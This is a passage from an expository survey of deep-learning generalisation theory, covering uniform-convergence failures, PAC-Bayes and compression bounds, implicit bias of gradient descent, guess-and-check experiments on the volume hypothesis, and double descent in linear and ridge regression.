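Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden neurons, trained to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. They built the bad data set by moving each training point to the other sphere and switching its label. The network misclassified all of these points, although its test error fell roughly as 1/√n. They conjecture that deep networks in general learn a simple boundary with many tiny distortions around the training points, which rarely affect new examples but make uniform convergence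 bounds fail. Because the task is artificial, the experiment shows that this can happen in a trained network, but not that it happens on photographs.

### Uniform convergence for interpolators only

The counterexample concerns two-sided bounds, which limit the difference between training and test error in both directions. The classifier that makes the bound fail has high training error and low test error. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro call this "not a particularly concerning failure mode" in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (2020). The argument does not rule out a one-sided bound, which only limits how far test error can exceed training error. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge this, but reply that existing proofs in effect bound the difference in both directions.

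Zhou and colleagues studied linear regression with a few useful features and very many weak "junk" features. The labels contain noise with variance σ², which is the lowest possible expected squared error on new examples. The minimum-norm interpolator's expected error approaches σ² as the number of training examples grows, because it fits the noise using the junk features, which barely affect its predictions on new examples.

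A two-sided bound still fails in this case. If the labels are pure noise, an interpolator trained on data with the signs of the junk features flipped predicts −y instead of y on the original data. Its squared error on each original example is (2y)², which averages 4σ², while its test error is about σ², so the gap is about 3σ². Over all weight vectors with norm no larger than that of the minimum-norm interpolator, the worst gap grows without limit.

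Zhou and colleagues then considered only weight vectors that also fit the training data exactly. Among those whose norm is at most α times the smallest norm that allows an exact fit, the highest test error approaches α²σ². A vector with a norm 10% above the smallest therefore has a test error at most 21% above the minimum, σ², in the limit. In this setting, a small norm and an exact fit together ensure good prediction, though neither is enough alone.

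Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, extended this to linear regression with any Gaussian inputs. For all interpolators of length at most B, the test error is at most about

B² × (average squared length of an input)/n.

In the example with junk features, the squared length of the shortest interpolator is about σ²n divided by the average squared length of an input. The bound then reduces to σ², the lowest possible error. The weights grow with the data set, as in Nagarajan and Kolter's experiments, but this formula accounts for the growth exactly.

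This bound stays above zero when labels are noisy, but it is still informative because it approaches the lowest possible test error. This qualifies the conclusion by Sterkenburg and colleagues that any bound on the gap would be vacuous in that case. They reason that an interpolator has no training error, so its gap is at least the noise level, however many examples there are. The proof depends on Gaussian inputs and a linear model with fixed features, which is its main limitation. Koehler and colleagues see no reason why a similar bound shouldn't hold more widely, but have not proved one for neural networks.

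### PAC-Bayes and compression bounds

Other bounds give up treating all functions equally. Before seeing the data, assign each function h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h satisfies

test error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

The proof, which Wilson gives in full, applies Hoeffding's inequality to each function h separately, with a failure probability of at most P(h)δ. These probabilities add up to at most δ. The proof does not use the total number of functions, so the class can be arbitrarily large.

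One way to assign P(h) is to choose a code that describes functions in bits and set P(h) to 2 to the power −b when h's description has b bits. The first term under the square root is then b ln 2/(2n), so a network that compresses to a small file gets a good bound, however many parameters it had before compression.

With 50,000 training images, a description of about 1,400 bits gives a penalty of 0.1, and one of about 144,000 bits gives a penalty of 1. Storing the 1,649,402 weights of the small Inception network at 32 bits each would give a penalty of about 19. Even perfect compression could not give a useful bound for a network that has memorised random labels for CIFAR-10, because the labels alone contain about 166,000 bits, which makes the penalty about 1.07. This bound can therefore distinguish real from random labels, unlike bounds based on VC dimension or Rademacher complexity.

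*PAC-Bayes* bounds generalise this by considering a distribution Q of trained networks instead of a single one. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence from P to Q, a measure of how much the two distributions differ. If small changes to the weights don't harm performance, Q can be spread out, and the penalty need not cover a precise description of every weight. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) stresses that the bound holds however training selects the network. The paper applies the idea to language models by compressing only the change in weights since pretraining.

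In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy obtained a non-vacuous bound of this type for networks trained on real MNIST labels and a vacuous one for noisy labels. Wilson also reports that in 2022 Lotfi and colleagues bounded the CIFAR-10 test error of a network with millions of weights at 16.6%, with at least 95% confidence. According to *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025), Lotfi and colleagues later gave the first non-vacuous bounds for large language models, first for whole documents and then for individual tokens.

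A non-vacuous bound can still be far from the actual error. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) gives a bound of 14.84 bits per token for GPT-2 Small, compared with 15.62 bits for random guessing. A loss of 14.84 bits is equivalent to guessing among about 29,000 equally likely tokens instead of 50,000. For the larger Gemma-2B, the bound is 13.60 bits, compared with 17.97 for random guessing. When the calibration set shrank from 200,000 to 32,000, the GPT-2 bound rose to about 20 bits and became vacuous.

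Even a tight bound may not explain why the original network predicts well. *Position* (2025), a critique of generalisation measures, examined the compression method behind the 16.6% result and found that most of the bound's value came from the training error that compression introduced, not from the complexity penalty. The Kullback–Leibler term also barely changed as the training set grew. In reply to such objections, Wilson says that compressed networks often perform nearly as well as the originals, and that the newer bounds for language models with billions of weights don't rely on this kind of compression.

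Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, measured description length without compressing the network. They trained on growing portions of the data and, at each stage, recorded how many bits the current model needed to encode the labels of the next portion. They then subtracted the bits that the final model needed for all the labels. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the difference had a correlation of more than 0.9 with the generalisation gap. The method needs no separate test set, but it scores each model on examples it has not yet seen, so the high correlation is less surprising than it would be for a measure of the final weights alone.

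### The dispute over simplicity

Wilson argues that these bounds support his view that a flexible model with a mild preference for simple functions is not mysterious. A polynomial of degree 150 has this preference if the penalty on its coefficients increases with the power of x. It fits simple data with a simple curve but can also fit pure noise. Wilson measures the simplicity of a function by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces it. Nobody can compute this length in general, but the size of a compressed file gives an upper limit. Wilson cites evidence that larger networks often compress better after training, which would explain why some of these bounds improve as networks grow.

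Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that this changes the meaning of simplicity. In the VC theorem, simplicity is a property of a class, and a class can be small even if every function in it is complicated, as with the 361 cubics above. Wilson's simplicity is a property of a single function and depends on the language used to describe it. A language with a one-word name for x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 would make that function simpler than f(x) = x. Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that compression bounds can be non-vacuous, but only when the functions that fit the data have short descriptions in the chosen code. Calling these functions simple does not explain why functions that fit real data should have short descriptions.

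They also say they know of no theorem linking the simplicity of individual models to generalisation in the way the VC theorem does for classes. Taken literally, this is too strong, because for any code fixed in advance, a low training error and a short description do guarantee a low test error, whatever the source of the data. But the proof relies only on the fact that few functions can have short descriptions, since at most 2^b functions can have descriptions of b bits. It would work equally well for a code that gave short descriptions to strange functions, so it provides no reason to prefer functions that people would call simple.

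Wilson has shown that a high-capacity model can be proved to predict well, and that such proofs exist for some real networks. Sterkenburg and colleagues have shown that these proofs don't explain why a particular code suits real data, when the counting argument shows that no code can suit most labellings. Wilson answers with evidence from Goldblum and colleagues, who found that neural networks and real-world data tend towards low Kolmogorov complexity. If that holds widely, it supplies the missing assumption, but as a fact about the data rather than a theorem.

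Ebtekar and colleagues try to justify the choice of code without assuming that the world is simple. They favour short programs that can use all the information already available to the learner. They prove that another predictor can outperform this ideal method only to the extent that its code already contains information about the data. No computer can run the ideal method, and they say the evidence that current AI systems approximate it is preliminary.

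## Experiments on why training finds a solution that generalises

A large network can fit the same training data exactly in many ways, and some of these solutions predict new examples badly. Training usually finds one that predicts well. Perhaps the optimiser's steps favour good solutions, or perhaps the architecture makes them so common that almost any method of fitting the data would find one. Neither can help with random labels, where every solution predicts at chance, so any explanation must also account for how the optimiser or architecture suits the data.

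### A starting point that leads to a bad solution

If the optimiser alone were responsible, then wherever it starts, it should find a solution that fits the training data and generalises. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (*Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, 2019) tested this by starting stochastic gradient descent (SGD) from a deliberately bad point. They made several copies of each training image, blanked out a random subset of the pixels in each copy, and gave every copy a random label. They trained a network until it fitted all of these random labels, without using the true ones, then continued training it on the original images with their true labels.

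The table gives their results for ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. *Momentum* adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one.

| Added to plain SGD | Test accuracy, random start | Test accuracy, bad start |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| Weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| Data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| Momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| All three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

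Training accuracy was above 99.9% in every case. With plain SGD, both networks fitted all 50,000 true labels, but the one with the bad start made almost three times as many errors on new images. The same happened with other architectures and image datasets, and on CIFAR-100 accuracy on new images fell by up to 40 points.

Plain SGD stayed close to the bad start. The weights changed by about 21% of their final length, compared with 95% from a random start. SGD evidently found a perfect fit nearby and stopped there.

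Liu and colleagues conclude that explicit regularisation matters much more than people had thought, because it penalises complicated models even far from any solution and so makes simple ones easier to find. But in their table, momentum alone removed nearly the whole gap, even though it does not penalise any model. At their setting of 0.9, momentum makes steps in a steady direction up to ten times as long, so part of the improvement may come simply from moving further. They used standard step sizes and acknowledge that unusually large ones might also let plain SGD escape.

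The experiment shows that SGD's success depends partly on where it starts. It doesn't suggest that ordinary training is likely to fail, because nobody trains networks this way in practice, and plain SGD reached about 85% every time from random starts.

### Gradient descent and the largest margin

For linear classifiers, we know exactly which solution gradient descent approaches. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied the *logistic loss*, a standard penalty for classification. For an input x with label y, either 1 or −1, it is

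log(1 + exp(−y w·x)).

The logistic loss of a linear classifier is close to zero when the prediction w·x is large and has the correct sign, but it never reaches zero. Once the classifier gets every training example right, gradient descent can always lower the loss further by lengthening the weight vector w, so w grows without limit. The classifications depend only on the direction of w. Soudry and colleagues proved that this direction approaches that of the *maximum-margin classifier*, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example.

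The argument goes as follows.

1. Each step adds a weighted sum of the training examples, multiplied by their labels. An example with y w·x = m gets a weight of about exp(−m), so examples near the boundary count for more.
2. As w grows, the differences between these weights become extreme. If two examples have m = 5 and m = 10, the nearer one counts about 150 times as much. When w doubles in length, it counts about 22,000 times as much.
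3. Late in training, the steps therefore consist almost entirely of the nearest examples, called *support vectors*. Because w grows without limit, these steps eventually swamp the starting weights and everything that happened early on.
4. The final direction is a sum of support vectors with no negative coefficients, and the maximum-margin classifier is the only one with this property.

Consider two training examples, (1, 0) with label 1 and (−3, −4) with label −1, and a boundary through the origin. The maximum-margin boundary is the vertical axis, which is 1 away from (1, 0), because every other line through the origin is closer to that point. Training starts with both weights at zero, and the first step is in the direction (1, 1), which tilts the boundary 45 degrees from the vertical axis. If the steps are very small and the penalty on each example is exp(−y w·x), the second weight levels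 off at ln(12)/5.5 ≈ 0.45, while the first keeps growing like the logarithm of training time. The tilt is 3.7 degrees after 1,000 units of time and 1.9 degrees after a million, and the loss falls by a factor of about 1,000 between those two times.

This slow convergence holds in general. The distance from the maximum-margin direction shrinks roughly as 1/log t, where t is the number of steps, while the loss shrinks as 1/t. Soudry and colleagues offer this as a reason test accuracy can keep improving long after training error reaches zero.

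The theorem holds for any starting weights, whereas with squared error the null-space part of the starting weights remains in the solution. The solution also depends on the algorithm. Changing one weight at a time leads to a classifier that maximises a different kind of margin, and Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, has another bias.

According to the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), the theorem can explain generalisation because standard error bounds guarantee that a classifier with a large margin predicts well. But this explanation only applies when a large margin exists. With enough features, a linear classifier can separate random labels too. Gradient descent then approaches the maximum-margin classifier for those labels, which still predicts at chance. The proof also assumes fixed features. In experiments by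 Liu and colleagues, the features changed during training, and the starting point still mattered after hundreds of passes through the data.

### When the smaller norm belongs to the worse model

Knowing which interpolator the optimiser reaches doesn't explain why some features work better than others. When Zhang and colleagues applied a wavelet transform to the MNIST digits (see the section on linear models), the minimum-norm interpolator's test error halved even though its norm rose, so choosing the model with the smaller norm would have meant choosing the worse one.

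Part of the problem is that norms in different sets of features are not on a common scale. Multiplying every feature by ten divides the minimum norm by ten without changing any predictions. The norm is more useful within one set of features. Zhang and colleagues describe deliberately building interpolators that generalise badly, and these have much larger norms than the minimum. But the training criterion was the same with and without the wavelet transform, so the improvement must have come from how well the features suited handwritten digits.

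### Flat minima and comparisons of optimisers

Another popular explanation is that SGD finds *flat minima*, solutions where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. Johannsen (2026), in *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, compared training with small and large batches. Small batches led to flatter solutions, whose largest curvature was 11.8 times lower, and test accuracy was 1.61 points higher. The study was small, the difference in accuracy was modest, and the link between flatness and accuracy is only a correlation.

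Flatness can't be the whole explanation, because in a linear model the loss has the same curvature at every perfect fit, as Zhang and colleagues point out. For the polynomials in the first section, the interpolators with c = 0 and c = 10 are equally flat, yet one has about 180 times the test error of the other. Whether the flattest solutions generalise can also depend on small details of the architecture. When the label is the XOR of two coordinates of a longer ±1 input, all the flattest two-layer ReLU networks without thresholds generalise, but with thresholds, one of the flattest gets every unseen input wrong.

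In *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, Yu and Morozov (2026) compared SGD with a quasi-Newton method, which uses estimates of the loss function's curvature as well as its gradient. They trained four kinds of small network on MNIST from 75 starting points each. The quasi-Newton method reached much lower training losses, but running it that far sharply raised the test loss for three of the four networks. With early stopping, the two methods had similar test losses.

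This is evidence that the optimiser matters, with two reservations. The networks had only tens of thousands of weights for 50,000 images, so they were hardly overparameterized. Test loss can also rise without any new mistakes, if a network assigns more probability to the wrong answers it already gives.

Other comparisons make the choice of optimiser look less important. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* reports on a convolutional network trained with 11 gradient methods and two that do not use gradients. The results differed somewhat, but all 13 methods produced networks that generalised far better than a linear model. The good generalisation may therefore come from something the methods share, such as the network itself.

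### Networks drawn at random

The most direct way to test the architecture's role is to remove the optimiser. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) did this in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* with a method they call *guess and check*. It draws all the weights at random, keeps the network if it classifies every training example correctly, and otherwise draws again. Because the method doesn't use gradient descent, gradient descent cannot explain what the networks it keeps have in common.

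The researchers used LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights, and drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. The network had to distinguish two classes from MNIST or CIFAR-10, with 2 to 32 training images and 10,000 test images. It could fit the training images while misclassifying all 10,000 test images, but guess and check rarely found weights that did this. The networks that guess and check found had test accuracy comparable to that of networks trained with SGD.

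Chiang and colleagues therefore proposed the *volume hypothesis*, which is that among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up far more space than those that don't.

Chiang and colleagues compared random and trained networks only at similar levels of training loss, after rescaling the weights. They write in their slides that without grouping networks by loss, SGD would do much better, because most of the networks that guess and check finds have a higher loss. They also tried larger training sets with two search methods that do not use gradients, and found similar accuracies. They acknowledge that this doesn't directly support the volume hypothesis, because these methods don't draw networks at random.

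*Neural Redshift* (2024) attributes the result to the fact that most random settings of a network's weights produce simple functions. The result persisted with a different loss function but disappeared with an architecture that lacks this bias towards simple functions. Simple functions are useful only if the true rule is simple too, so this explanation again depends on the data.

### Why a random interpolator can generalise

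Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, proved a version of the volume hypothesis. They assumed that a small network generated the labels and that each weight takes one of finitely many values. Under these assumptions, a large network drawn at random from all those that fit the training data generalises well, given enough examples.

The reason is that a large network can contain a small one in a huge number of ways. Suppose every layer of the large network has 1,000 neurons, and reproducing the teacher takes only 10 of them per layer. If the thresholds of the other 990 neurons are high enough, those neurons always output zero. The weights leaving them, which make up 99% of the weights between two layers, can then take any value because they only multiply zero.

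Suppose that k weights have to take particular values and that each weight has Q possible values. At least a fraction 1/Qᵏ of all weight settings then computes the teacher's function, and all of these fit the training data. By contrast, a network with a test error above ε gets n random training examples right with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than exp(−εn). The probability that a random interpolator has a test error above ε is therefore at most

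Qᵏ exp(−εn).

The free weights don't appear in this formula, which comes from a PAC-Bayes argument that gives every setting of the weights equal prior probability. With ten layers like the one above, about 100,000 of the 10 million weights are constrained. If Q is 16, about 2.8 million examples guarantee a test error below 10%, compared with about 280 million if every weight were constrained. But 2.8 million is still 56 times the size of CIFAR-10's training set, so this kind of guarantee is better at explaining how random interpolators can generalise than at predicting how well they do.

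Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, extended the theorem to continuous weights. Exact copies of the teacher then have zero volume, because each constrained weight would have to equal a single number. They instead count networks whose weights are close to the teacher's, which works as long as small changes to the teacher's weights change its output only slightly. If the teacher has width w and depth d and the large network has width W and depth D, the test error is at most about

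wdWD/n,

ignoring constants and logarithms. In both versions the bound grows with the large network's width, but more slowly than its number of weights.

Madhow and Wang also prove an error bound for the case where some training labels are wrong. Their proof uses a slightly larger teacher, with extra neurons that change the output only at the mislabelled points. The bound on the error, measured against the true rule, includes a term of about W times the share of wrong labels, where W is the network's width. For a network 1,000 neurons wide, the bound is informative only if fewer than one label in 1,000 is wrong.

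Madhow and Wang acknowledge that nobody trains networks by drawing random interpolators, but studying this rule isolates what the architecture contributes. Assuming a small teacher also makes the role of the data explicit. Random labels have no such teacher, so the theorem gives no guarantee for them, even with the same architecture.

### Separating the optimiser from the architecture

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the guess-and-check experiment and found a problem with the comparison. They trained 2,000 LeNet networks with SGD and drew 2,000 by guess and check, using 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7. With starting weights between −1 and 1, as in the original experiment, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check. But weights this large produce large outputs, so the loss and its gradients nearly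 vanish as soon as every training image is classified correctly, and SGD effectively stops.

SGD reached 96.3% with Kaiming initialisation, the usual method, which scales the starting weights to the size of each layer. The results of guess and check barely changed, because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number does not change which class this network predicts.

Guessing has an error rate of about 50%, random interpolators had 17.2%, and networks trained by gradient descent had 3.7%. These figures suggest that most of the improvement over guessing did not need gradient descent, but that gradient descent removed almost four fifths of the remaining errors. When Peleg and Hein started SGD from networks found by guess and check, it improved nearly all of them, even though they already fitted the training data. The starting points used by Liu and colleagues were much harder for SGD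 to escape, perhaps because those networks had first learned thousands of random labels.

Peleg and Hein then varied the size of the network, using three architectures and pairs of classes from both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

| Change | Trained with SGD | Guess and check | Share of random networks that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| More width | More accurate | About the same | About the same |
| More depth | Same or less accurate | Less accurate | Smaller |

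Peleg and Hein conclude that width helps because SGD finds solutions with larger margins in wider networks, while depth hurts because of the architecture. Chiang and colleagues had reported that random networks also improve with width, but Peleg and Hein attribute this to how that study rescaled the weights before grouping networks by loss. The trend reverses with a different rescaling. Without grouping, average accuracy hardly depends on width, and this comparison is more reliable because it needs no rescaling.

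The narrowest network became much more accurate when trained on 400 images instead of a few dozen. Narrow networks therefore have good solutions that also fit the smaller training sets, but SGD does not find them from so few images.

### From a few images to large networks

Guess and check is limited to tiny training sets because the number of guesses needed grows exponentially with the number of examples. A classifier that flips a coin fits 16 binary labels about once in 65,000 tries and 32 labels about once in 4 billion. Random networks fit the labels more often than coin flips do, but not often enough to make large training sets practical.

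The number of random networks that must be sampled to find one that fits the training set depends on test accuracy. Among random networks that fit n examples, the share that also fits one more is, on average, their test accuracy. The chance that a random network fits the whole training set is therefore roughly the product of these accuracies as examples are added one at a time. Even if the accuracy were 99.9% at every step, only about one random network in 5 × 10²¹ would fit 50,000 examples. So the volume hypothesis could be true for large training sets but impossible to test by sampling.

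It is risky to extrapolate from 16 or 32 images to larger data sets. With so few examples, a general tendency towards simple functions may be most of what a network needs to generalise. With more data, a network can also learn detailed features, and depth might help with that. Peleg and Hein say they do not consider depth harmful in general. They suspect that random deep networks would also do well with enough data, but they cannot check this.

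Theory does not settle the effect of size either. In matrix factorisation, which is a simplified model of a neural network as a product of several matrices, solutions found by guess and check provably generalise worse as width increases and better as depth increases. The depth result is the opposite of what Peleg and Hein observed, while the width result gives a case where guess and check provably generalises worse than gradient descent.

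Random guessing works in large language models if it starts from weights that are already good. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added small random changes to the weights of trained models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, then tested the changed models on tasks such as arithmetic puzzles and programming. In larger models, a larger share of the changes improved the score. Keeping the 50 best versions and combining their answers by vote mostly matched or beat standard methods of further training that used the same amount of training computation. Part of the gain came from better formatting of answers rather than better reasoning.

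This was not true of untrained models. Gan and Isola call the chance of guessing a working language model from scratch astronomically small. In a small experiment on predicting curves, they found that good solutions became common near a model's weights only after it had trained on several types of curve. Their result applies to a small region around weights that gradient descent had already found, whereas the volume hypothesis concerns all the weights that fit the data. The result suggests that the choice of optimiser matters less once a network has learned useful features, but the networks in the study still needed gradient descent to learn those features.

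## Why test error peaks in linear regression when parameters equal data points

Linear regression with fixed features is simple enough that we can calculate the test error at every model size instead of measuring it. The error rises to a peak as the number of parameters approaches the number of examples, then falls, even though every model beyond the peak can fit any labels.

### Bias and variance on both sides of the threshold

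Suppose each of n training examples has p independent features with mean zero and variance 1. The label is a weighted sum of the features plus noise with variance σ². The signal strength r² is the sum of the squared true weights, and γ = p/n is the number of parameters per example. The fit is the solution that gradient descent reaches from zero, which is ordinary least squares when p < n and the minimum-norm interpolator when p > n.

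With features like these, the expected squared error on a new example is σ² plus the squared distance between the fitted and the true weights. That distance is the *excess error*, the part that a better fit could remove. Hastie and colleagues proved that as n and p grow with γ fixed, the excess error approaches

σ²γ/(1 − γ) when γ < 1,

r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) when γ > 1.

The terms with σ² are the variance, and the term with r² is the squared bias. Below γ = 1 there is no bias, because least squares recovers the true weights on average. Above γ = 1, the n examples give information about only n of the p directions in weight space. The minimum-norm interpolator has no component in the other directions, so it misses a fraction 1 − n/p of the signal on average.

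The table gives the values for σ² = 1 and r² = 5.

| γ | Squared bias | Variance | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 1.1 | 0.45 | 10 | 10.45 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 0.11 | 4.61 |

At γ = 1 the formula gives an infinite variance. The variance rises much faster than it did for the five points in the first section, where new examples appeared only at the training positions. With that restriction, the variance at γ = 0.9 would be 0.9 instead of 9.

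Predicting zero for every input gives an excess error of 5. To the right of the peak, the error drops below 5 at γ = 1.25, reaches a minimum of 3.47 at γ ≈ 1.8, and then rises back towards 5. Every model with γ below about 0.78 has an error lower than 3.47, so in this setting the second descent never reaches an error as low as that of the best small model.

But the setting favours small models. Whatever p is, the true rule uses exactly the p features in the model, with a total strength of 5. A small γ therefore means that the true rule is smaller as well as the model, which makes the problem easier because there are fewer weights to estimate.

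### How small singular values magnify noise

Two examples with two features show where the peak comes from. Let the rows of features be (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) and both true weights be 1, so that the labels without noise are 1 and 1.1. Suppose noise adds 0.1 to the first label and subtracts 0.1 from the second. The only weights that fit the noisy labels are 1.1 and −1. The second weight is wrong by 2, which is 20 times the noise in either label, because the only information about it is the difference of 0.1 between the rows.

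The *singular values* of a feature matrix measure this kind of weakness. Each one is the size of the change in the training predictions when the weights move one unit in a particular direction. In the example they are about 1.42 and 0.07, so fitting a little noise in the weak direction takes a large change in the weights. In general, the fit divides the noise in each direction by that direction's singular value s, so the variance is σ² times the sum of 1/s² over the non-zero singular values.

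With 100 examples and Gaussian features, the smallest singular value of the feature matrix is about 3 for 50 features, 0.05 for 100 and 4 for 200. *Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon* (2023) proves that, for any feature matrix, random or not, adding a column never raises the smallest singular value until there are as many columns as examples, and never lowers it after that.

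A third feature, with values 1 and −1 in the two examples and a true weight of zero, shows how extra columns help. The rows become (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0.1, −1), which are at right angles, and both singular values are about 1.4. The same noise now moves the minimum-norm weights by only 0.1. The squared distance from the true weights falls from 4 to 0.9, even though the new feature is unrelated to the label. Nearly all of the remaining 0.9 is bias. The second weight is 0.05 instead of 1 because the other two features can fit the labels with smaller weights.

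For Gaussian features, a geometric argument gives the exact variance. When p is above n, the variance is a sum over the training examples. Each contributes σ² divided by the squared distance from its row to the space that the other rows span. The other n − 1 rows leave p − n + 1 dimensions free, so this squared distance is the sum of p − n + 1 squared Gaussian numbers. Its reciprocal averages 1/(p − n − 1), and the n examples together contribute

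σ²n/(p − n − 1),

which approaches σ²/(γ − 1) for large n. When p is below n, the same argument for columns gives σ²p/(n − p − 1).

Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, derived the exact average error over data sets for any finite n and p, and found that it is infinite when p is n − 1, n or n + 1. Any single data set has a finite error, but a few have a row or column so close to the span of the others that they make the average infinite.

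### When the larger model wins

To compare small and large models of the same problem, we need a fixed true rule and models that leave out some of its features. Belkin, Hsu and Xu considered a rule with 100 features, a total signal strength of 1 and a noise variance of 0.04, with 40 training examples. The table shows the test error (including the noise) that their formula gives when features are chosen at random and when they are added in order of usefulness. In the second case, the squared true weights fall off as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on.

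| Features in the model | Random choice | Most useful first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 14 | 1.40 | 0.12 |
| 38 | 25.7 | 1.9 |
| 42 | 25.4 | 2.0 |
| 53 | 2.3 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

If features are selected at random, the best model uses all 100, and any model with between 1 and 72 features does worse than always predicting zero. If the most useful features are selected first, the best model uses only 14, and its error is less than a fifth of the full model's. The second descent is therefore most useful to someone who doesn't know which features matter. Belkin, Hsu and Xu associate ordered selection with scientific work, where people choose features carefully, and random selection with machine learning, where features are plentiful but individually weak.

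Omitted features also explain why a peak can appear when the labels contain no noise. The model's features cannot predict the part of the label that depends on the omitted ones, so that part has the same effect as noise. *The Geometry of Over-parameterized Regression and Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) found such a peak in simulations where the labels were an exact linear function of the inputs but the model used random ReLU features.

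Hastie and colleagues call a model that omits relevant features *misspecified*. They study how quickly added features must capture the signal for a small model to have the lowest test error. In their example, the share of the signal that the model misses is (1 + γ)^(−a). The values below are again for σ² = 1 and r² = 5.

- **Slow pick-up (a = 1.5):** the best small model has an excess error of 4.93, at γ ≈ 0.1. The best large one has 4.33, at γ ≈ 3.5.
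- **Fast pick-up (a = 5):** the best small model has an excess error of 2.2, at γ ≈ 0.4. The best large one has 3.5, at γ ≈ 1.9.

The large model does only modestly better in the slow case, since predicting zero gives an error of 5. As γ grows further, the minimum-norm weights become too small to predict anything, and the error returns to 5, its value with no features. *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) notes that when the two ends of the curve are equal, any rise above that level must lead to a second descent.

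The error can also keep falling for as long as p grows. In the *latent-space model* of Hastie and colleagues, the label depends on d hidden quantities, and each feature is a noisy measurement of a mixture of them. A new feature adds another measurement of the same d quantities but no new unknowns to the true rule, and with enough measurements the errors average out. If each feature is half signal and half noise, even the best possible predictor misses a share 1/(1 + p/d) of the signal. With 20 hidden quantities, that share is 17% for 100 features and 1% for 2,000. The error of the minimum-norm interpolator still peaks at p = n, but it then falls steadily and is lowest in the limit of infinitely many features. Hastie and colleagues note that this model matches the behaviour of neural networks better than a model with independent features does.

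A recent calculation replaces Gaussian features with waves. Xu, Shen and Zhao (2026), in *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models*, take a function on a circle that is a sum of D waves, observe it with noise at n of D evenly spaced points, and fit it with p of the waves, choosing both points and waves at random. Let a = n/D and b = p/D, and let the signal have a total energy of 1 and the noise σ². For large D, the excess error approaches

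1 − 2b + (1 + σ²)b(1 − b)/(a − b) when b < a,

1 − 2a + (1 + σ²)a(1 − a)/(b − a) when b > a.

Belkin, Hsu and Xu had already solved the case without noise for b > a. If a is 0.4 and σ² is 0.04, the error is 1 with no waves, 1.4 with a fifth of them, 2.7 with half and 0.62 with all. Xu and colleagues say large models tend to do better when there is little noise, but their formulas give an exact threshold. Using every wave gives a lower error than any smaller model when σ² is below 1, and predicting zero is best when it is above 1.

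### A ridge penalty removes the peak

*Ridge regression* minimises the squared training error plus λ times the sum of squared weights. In a direction with singular value s, it multiplies the noise by

s/(s² + λ)

instead of 1/s. This factor is never larger than 1/(2√λ), so a tiny singular value can no longer do any damage.

With independent features, the best λ is pσ²/r². For 100 examples, 100 features, σ² = 1 and r² = 5, this gives λ = 20. In a direction with a singular value of 0.05, the factor drops from 20 to 0.0025. In a direction with a singular value of 15, it hardly changes, from 0.067 to 0.061. The penalty nearly eliminates the contribution of directions about which the data contain almost no information, and has little effect on the others.

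The best penalty lowers the excess errors in the first table from 1, 9, 10.45, 3.5 and 4.61 to 0.74, 1.59, 1.98, 3.11 and 4.59. At γ = 1, it lowers the error from infinity to 1.8. In practice nobody knows σ² and r², but Hastie and colleagues proved that *leave-one-out cross-validation* finds an equally good penalty in the limit. This method tries several values of λ and scores each by how well it predicts every training example from a fit to all the others. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) reports that even a small penalty removed the peak on synthetic and real data.

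*Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020) proved a stronger result for Gaussian inputs that vary equally in every direction. With the best penalty, adding examples never raises the expected test error, at any finite sample size. Increasing the model size never raises it either, if each model uses a random projection of the inputs to fewer dimensions.

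However, larger models are not always better, even with a tuned penalty. In the misspecified example with a = 2, the best excess error is about 3.5 at γ = 0.5, 3.2 at γ = 1 and 3.5 at γ = 2. The error is lowest near γ = 1, where the fit without a penalty is worst. This doesn't contradict Nakkiran and colleagues, because their random projections capture the signal at a steady rate, whereas here each new feature captures less than the one before, and the penalty applies equally to all of them.

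A ridge fit does not match the training labels exactly, so these results also show how much interpolation raises test error. With independent features, the tuned ridge fit always has lower test error than the interpolator. In the latent-space model, however, the best penalty is zero when p is much larger than n, even with noisy labels. This is because a ridge penalty adds the same amount to every diagonal entry of ΦΦᵀ, where Φ is the feature matrix, and the measurement noise in the features already does roughly that.

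### How more data can raise the error

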